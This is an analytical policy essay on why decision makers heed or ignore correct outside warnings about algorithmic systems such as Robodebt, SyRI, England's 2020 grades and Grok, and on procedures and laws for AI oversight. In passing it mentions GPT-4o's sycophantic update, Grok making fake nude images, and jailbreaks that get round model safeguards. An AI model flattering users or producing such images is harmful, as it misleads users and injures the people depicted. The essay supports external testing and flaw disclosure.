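Nearly every warning in the table is specific, because a case had to include a specific warning to be worth studying, so the table can't show whether vague warnings are ignored more often. Being specific was not enough to get a warning heeded, since all seven unheeded warnings described how the system would fail or whom it would harm. Gladsaxe stopped even though some of its critics misunderstood the model.

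Expertise was not enough to get a warning heeded either. The clearest example is a warning about the A-level grades, which Britain's Covid inquiry has revealed in more detail. Jon Coles, a former senior official at the Department for Education, ran United Learning, a group of schools. The inquiry's record of the *Letter from Jon Coles (United Learning)* shows that he wrote to Gavin Williamson on 10 July 2020. According to Civil Service World's *DfE gives full backing to Ofqual over exam grade fiasco*, he told Williamson that the model would be only 75% accurate, so hundreds of thousands of students would get the wrong grades.

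That figure is less damning than it sounds, because Sherwood puts the reliability of ordinary exam grades at about the same level. But Tes reports that Coles told the inquiry Williamson had replied, "I think you might be right, Jon, but I think it's too late now". Williamson told the inquiry he didn't recall saying this. If Coles remembers correctly, his warning changed nothing even though he had largely persuaded the minister.

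The exam board Cambridge Assessment says it warned education ministers about serious flaws two weeks before the A-level results, and had also told Ofqual about a flaw. Ofqual called the claim "astonishing", according to Tes' *Exam board 'warned DfE about grading problems in July'* (2020).

Apollo, Hacktron and Apple's critics all succeeded through expertise, without a formal veto. Anthropic could correct an unfinished model, OpenAI could repair its flaw within a day, and Apple could drop its plan without losing a promised saving. No government in the table clearly abandoned a whole system because of good arguments from outsiders without a veto, although the US immigration agency may have.

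Governments can respond to expert criticism without being forced to, at least before they have come to depend on a system. Redden and colleagues found that New Zealand's social development minister decided against a model for predicting child abuse after hearing concerns about it. They also found that the German state of Baden-Württemberg gave up a predictive policing program after a four-year trial and an independent review it had invited.

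### Veto power

The Australian disability assessments are the only case in which someone outside the project clearly vetoed it before launch. The states stopped the plan against the federal minister's wishes and despite worries about costs. This is strong evidence that a veto can overcome the other obstacles, but it is only one case.

Whoever holds a veto also has to be willing to use it. American regulators could have acted over Grok, but on the public record they did nothing. Rhode Island's food stamp regulator had little money to withhold and never ordered the state to stop.

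Courts can force a government to act, but their rulings usually come too late, as with SyRI and Robodebt. Among cancelled systems, Redden and colleagues counted ten legal challenges, of which eight had succeeded and one was pending. That success rate is misleading because a list of cancelled systems leaves out those that survived a lawsuit. Lawsuits also take a lot of money and time. Johnson and colleagues report that lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time, roughly a year's work for one person, to settle a case about an algorithm that set care budgets.

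### Secrecy

Secrecy clearly hindered outsiders before Robodebt and the A-level results, but warnings were also dismissed when outsiders had information about the system. Amsterdam briefed its welfare panel, the Dutch government showed its advisers the draft SyRI law, Rhode Island's regulator knew about the defects, and anyone could try Grok.

However, all four heeded warnings came from people who had seen a published plan or could test the system themselves. Such access may therefore be almost necessary for a warning to be heeded, but not sufficient.

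Missouri and Arkansas both planned to use an algorithm to decide who gets care at home. Arkansas left the algorithm out of its public notice, so critics objected too late. Missouri published its algorithm for comment in advance. Legal aid groups and researchers then worked with home care nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients. The groups and researchers found errors in the algorithm's logic and found that the plan would mean severe cuts for many people. *The Fall of an Algorithm* cites Missouri as an example of early publication, and notes that some owners who published early dropped their systems before doing any harm.

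### Deadlines, savings and alternatives

Five of the seven unheeded warnings threatened a deadline or a promised saving, compared with one of the four heeded ones. The other two unheeded warnings, about SyRI and Grok, involved no known deadline or budgeted saving. The Dutch government may have been committed to fighting fraud this way, which would fit Meyer and colleagues' point about policies that officials already favour.

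A deadline can also be an excuse. Coles wrote 34 days before the A-level results, which was probably too late to design a better model. But Williamson could have prepared in July to fall back on teachers' grades, despite their faults.

Every system in the table had some alternative, so having one doesn't separate the heeded warnings from the rest. But the alternatives became harder to use over time. Indiana moved its caseworkers to a contractor and Rhode Island laid off staff, so going back would have meant rebuilding the old service. Johnson and colleagues found that owners could drop a stand-alone chatbot much more easily than an algorithm that other parts of a bureaucracy relied on. When courts ruled against benefits algorithms, officials had to set up a new process in a hurry.

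### Who would bear the harm

The heeded and unheeded warnings differ most clearly in who would bear the harm. In all seven unheeded cases, it would fall mainly on people who were neither the decision maker nor its paying customers, such as students, claimants or strangers in photos. In three of the four heeded cases, it threatened the company that had to decide, or its customers. This fits the earlier argument that officials who bear little of the loss from a failure have a reason to ignore good warnings.

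It also fits Johnson's finding that owners abandoned consumer products faster than systems that officials use on other people. Grok is a consumer product, but its fake nudes harm the people depicted, not the users who request them. The important distinction may therefore be whether the people at risk can protect themselves by switching to another product, which someone whose photo is altered by a stranger can't do.

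Australia's disability assessments are an exception to this pattern. Disabled people would have borne the harm, but they still won when state ministers blocked the plan. The ministers answered to voters, and because they had not designed the plan, they could side with its critics without admitting a mistake.

### How much the warning asks for

Decision makers often accepted the part of a warning that they could address with smaller changes. They did this with Robodebt, SyRI and Smart Check, leaving the main plan intact each time.

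*A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) distinguishes claims about what will happen, why it matters and what to do about it. An official can accept the first two and reject the third, as Coles says Williamson did. Counting such a warning as a failure of persuasion would obscure the fact that the official rejected only the recommended action.

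Rhode Island offers the best comparison because the project and the state officials stayed the same while the timing changed. The state followed federal advice to delay in June 2016 but rejected a federal warning that September. Federal officials knew at least as much by then, so a lack of expertise can't explain the change. The state had already postponed twice and was counting on the savings, which made a third delay more costly.

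Outsiders seem more likely to be heeded when they make a modest request early. But a modest request is sometimes the wrong one. Improving the Robodebt website, for example, could not have made income averaging lawful.

### Why the table can't prove a cause

Thirteen cases are very few for seven conditions. Even if each condition were simply present or absent, the seven could combine in 128 ways, so most combinations never appear among the cases.

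The conditions also tend to occur together. When critics of government systems failed, claimants or students would bear the harm, outsiders usually had no veto, and the government often had a saving or a deadline to protect. In the three cases where the harm threatened a company or its customers, the company could also act cheaply, so either the low cost or the threat could explain why it listened.

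The pattern about who bears the harm may be due to chance. Leaving out the two unclear cases, decision makers heeded four of the 11 warnings, including all three about harm to a company or its customers. Four warnings picked at random would include those three only 2.4% of the time. But with seven conditions to try, the chance that at least one would do this well by luck is about 16%, assuming the conditions are independent. The real chance is probably higher, because the outcomes were known before anyone filled in the table, and several entries could reasonably go the other way. One example is the entry for Apollo's warning about Claude, since Anthropic might have corrected the fault without it.

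## Which procedures make a correct warning harder to ignore?

Correct outside warnings failed mostly because the decision maker held the test results, did not have to answer the outsiders and would not bear the harm. A procedure can change those conditions even if the decision maker is no more willing to listen. The evidence for each of the five procedures below comes from only a few cases, and nobody seems to have tested them by imposing them on some projects and not others.

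### Publishing the model and its tests before launch

One procedure is for the system's owner to publish a description that outsiders can work through, including error rates for the groups affected, while the system can still be changed. Missouri gave critics a chance to examine its home care algorithm at that stage, but Arkansas did not. The Royal Commission on Robodebt similarly wanted Australian departments to open their business rules to independent experts.

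California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires developers to publish a summary of a model's features and risks before they deploy it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Publishing the summary an hour before deployment would presumably comply. A legislative committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) adds that the bill set no specific standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, so a company with weak tests can comply by describing those tests.

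Publication takes little work once the tests exist, but it can help people cheat. Lodewijk Asscher gave that reason for not telling people that SyRI had flagged them. An owner who worries about this can still publish the error rates and withhold the exact warning signs.

### A duty to answer in writing

Under one procedure, the system's owner must reply to every specific warning by a deadline, state which claims it accepts and why it rejects the others, and publish the exchange. The Dutch government does this with the Council of State's advice. In the case of SyRI, the government added some safeguards in response but did not resolve the council's main objection.

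Requiring a written answer to a warning matters most when the system's owner has no good answer. If Human Services had been required to give ACOSS a reasoned reply about income averaging in January 2017, it would have had to cite legal advice it had never obtained.

Answering warnings takes staff time. If each of the 70 warnings in the earlier invented example took two working days to answer, the total would be 140 days, less than one official's working year. Officials could easily reduce this duty to a formality by sending a standard letter, like the prepared lines that Australian ministers gave the press, so somebody other than the owner has to judge whether a reply deals with the claim.

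### Stopping rules fixed before a pilot

One procedure is for the owner to write down, before a pilot starts, which results would end the project and who will decide. Amsterdam decided in advance to end Smart Check if it proved biased, and did so when it was. Colorado also had an accuracy target for its benefits system, but launched the system without meeting it because nobody outside could enforce the target.

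The rule also needs enough data behind it. Suppose a model wrongly flags 11% of women and 9% of men, roughly the gap in Amsterdam's pilot. To have an 80% chance of telling this apart from luck, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.11 and p₂ = 0.09, the required sample is about 3,500 women and 3,500 men. Amsterdam scored nearly 1,600 applications in three or four months, so reaching that sample would have taken well over a year. A city that can't wait could reverse the burden of proof and continue only if the pilot rules out a serious gap. But with 1,600 people and a 10% rate of wrongful flags, even a pilot that found no difference could not rule out a true gap of nearly three percentage points.

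AI companies that follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) set measurable risk levels for each major danger and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until they have reduced the risk. However, the company sets the levels, takes the measurements and can revise the document that defines the levels, though it must log each revision. A fixed rule can also miss a failure that nobody listed. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so a rule based on its tests would not have blocked the GPT-4o update.

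### Outside review that can delay a release

One procedure is to bar a system from launching until an independent body has examined it. Australia's state ministers stopped the disability assessments because they had the power to block them, whereas Rhode Island's food stamp regulator only warned.

No reviewer has quite this power over AI models in Europe or the United States. The European Union's AI Office comes closest. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to models, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It sent its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But companies don't need its approval to launch. Under the code, they must give the office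 a risk report by release day, though the office can let a company that has filed an interim version deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028 and check whether a company complies with the law, not whether a model is ready. A US Senate draft from September would go further and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

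The main drawback of review is delay. A reviewer who is blamed for failures but not for lost benefits has the opposite conflict of interest from the owner and will tend to hold up too much. A time limit would help. Review can also become a formality when the owner picks and pays the reviewer, as partly happened in Rhode Island.

### Protected channels for reporting flaws

A protected channel gives outsiders a place to report a flaw and a promise that the company won't punish them for finding it. Software companies have long had such channels, which can lead to quick repairs, as OpenAI's did after Hacktron reported a flaw.

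In 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT, Ruth Appel of Stanford and 32 co-authors proposed a version for AI in a paper called *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts:

- **A standard report.** Testers would fill in a common template, so that a company can reproduce the flaw and judge how urgent it is. In return they would follow good-faith rules, such as doing no harm to users and protecting their privacy.
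- **Safe harbours.** Many companies' terms forbid outsiders to probe their models. Companies would promise not to sue good-faith testers (a legal safe harbour) or close their accounts (a technical one).
- **A Disclosure Coordination Center.** Flaws in one model often exist in others built in a similar way. The centre would pass reports to every company concerned and keep a public record of what each did.

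According to Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight Institute, the paper also recommends that governments make safe harbours compulsory and, when buying AI, favour systems that outsiders have evaluated. The institute campaigns for such protections.

Part of this now exists in FLARE-AI, a website that prepares one report for many recipients. It has six compulsory fields and up to 30 in all. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), who present the site in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. In July 2026 the site delivered reports to only a few organisations. A month later, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting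 round a model's safeguards. There is no good evidence yet on whether the proposal gets more flaws fixed.

The channel would also help testers more than forecasters. The fifteen groups could have used it to report that Grok was making nude videos of people who looked real, but not to warn that xAI might lift its limit on real photos, because that hadn't happened. A channel also doesn't help if reports stall there, as Patrick Wardle's did at OpenAI.

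### What the law requires of AI companies

The rules that matter most here are the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter only. It doesn't list Meta.

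| December 2026 | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes, for signatories | Yes | From January 2027 |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exemptions | Company must describe any | No outside audit |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protected, mainly by separate EU law | Protected | Apparently left to general employment law |
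| Must the company answer an uninvited outsider? | No | No | No |

The code has the strongest rules on evaluation. Signatories must have qualified outsiders test a model before release, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. A company is exempt if it searches early and can't find an evaluator, or if its model is no more capable than one already judged safe and has no known differences that would add to the risk. An update like GPT-4o's might well have qualified for the second exemption, since OpenAI didn't know the update had made the model more sycophantic.

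After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. But evaluators have to apply and meet the company's criteria, so an outsider with a correct warning isn't automatically protected.

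California doesn't require outside evaluation. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a company has to describe how third parties were involved in its risk assessments. Members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. The definition covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury (Mayer Brown, 2025), so it isn't clear that the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified. Under the EU code, a company has five days to report a serious cyberattack by its model. California exempts incident reports from its public records law (CalMatters' *SB 53*) and anonymises its yearly summary, so an outsider may never learn what the company told the state.

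New York will likewise let the public report incidents but gives them no right to sue, according to IRMI. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company at that threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours.

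Employees have better protection than outsiders. California's SB 53 gives them a secure channel and requires companies to post their rights at work. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) welcomes these provisions despite its critical title. In Europe, legal protection against retaliation has covered reports of AI Act violations since 2 August 2026. The AI Office's anonymous reporting tool is for people with a professional connection to the company, such as employees, contractors and shareholders (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

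None of the three requires a company to respond to an uninvited outsider. Europe's public complaint form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. Businesses that build on those models have a separate channel for such complaints, but campaign groups do not.

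Outsiders in Europe have one indirect way to get a danger onto a company's list of a model's risks. They can convince the AI Office's panel of independent scientists, because signatories must take account of relevant information from the office and the panel when they write the list.

### The companies' objections

Outside testers may see trade secrets, so the EU code requires evaluators to agree to protect commercial information, while letting them control the publication of their findings. This seems fair, and it is far less restrictive than the terms the Royal Statistical Society feared from Ofqual.

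A delay of twenty business days is long for a company that updates its models every few weeks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, also argues that outside assessments can complement internal processes but not replace them, because internal teams know their systems best. This is true, but it supports having both. The delay is harder to justify for small updates, so exempting them makes sense, provided that the company tests for changes in behaviour as well as ability.

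A published jailbreak helps criminals until the company fixes it, and a model without safeguards could be stolen once outsiders have access to it. Private reporting with a publication deadline mostly solves the first problem, and companies can reduce the second by giving access on their own premises. The code allows more than 30 business days if publication would make a serious danger worse. Companies could abuse that exception, so someone else should decide when it applies.

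After this year's flood of false bug reports, the strongest objection is that there would be too many poor reports. A system like FLARE-AI could make this worse, because one careless report sent to 12 companies wastes 12 people's time. A coordination centre would have to check reports before passing them on, and somebody would have to pay for that. A duty to answer should cover only specific warnings that come with evidence, and should let a company answer duplicates together.

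### England's exam grades under the five procedures

A protected channel would have changed the least in 2020, because Duong and the MPs could already speak freely. The exception is the two Fellows whom the Royal Statistical Society proposed for Ofqual's group. If they had joined and reported a problem on 1 May, the EU code's limit would have allowed them to publish it by mid-June.

Publication before the results would have helped more. In Civil Service World's *Five data-ethics and AI experts on... what we can learn*, Jeni Tennison of the Open Data Institute points out that Ofqual's own checks missed the advantage for private schools that the press found after the results. Ofqual said it feared that schools would work out their students' grades early. But its accuracy tests used 2019 results, so it could have published those error rates in early July without revealing anyone's grade. People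 would then have known how often the model's grades were likely to differ from exam grades, especially in small classes. Ofqual would have replied that ordinary marking is unreliable too, and people would have had that argument five weeks before the results.

A duty to answer within ten working days would have required a reply to the Education Committee by 24 July instead of 24 September. In the same Civil Service World article, Cori Crider of the campaign group Foxglove suggests the government could have told the public that it was limiting grade inflation even though this meant unfair results for bright students in struggling schools. Ministers might have defended that choice, but they would have found it hard to express surprise in August after announcing it.

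It is more doubtful that outside review would have helped. The Office for Statistics Regulation could have made its 2021 criticisms in June 2020 if checking the model had been its job. But a reviewer who accepted the ministers' aim might have approved the method. Because universities needed grades in August, a power to delay would also have been of little use, and the reviewer would have needed the power to order an alternative.

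A stopping rule would probably have made the most difference, if officials had chosen the right one. A rule about accuracy might not have stopped the model, because Ofqual judged it about as accurate as exam marking. The plan's real safeguard was the autumn exams. In March, officials could have committed in writing to drop the calculated grades if, on 1 July, the autumn exams were no longer a realistic second chance. By Taylor's account, they no longer were by July, so the rule would have applied about six weeks before results day. Students would still have received teachers' inflated grades, but universities would have had those weeks to plan for them.
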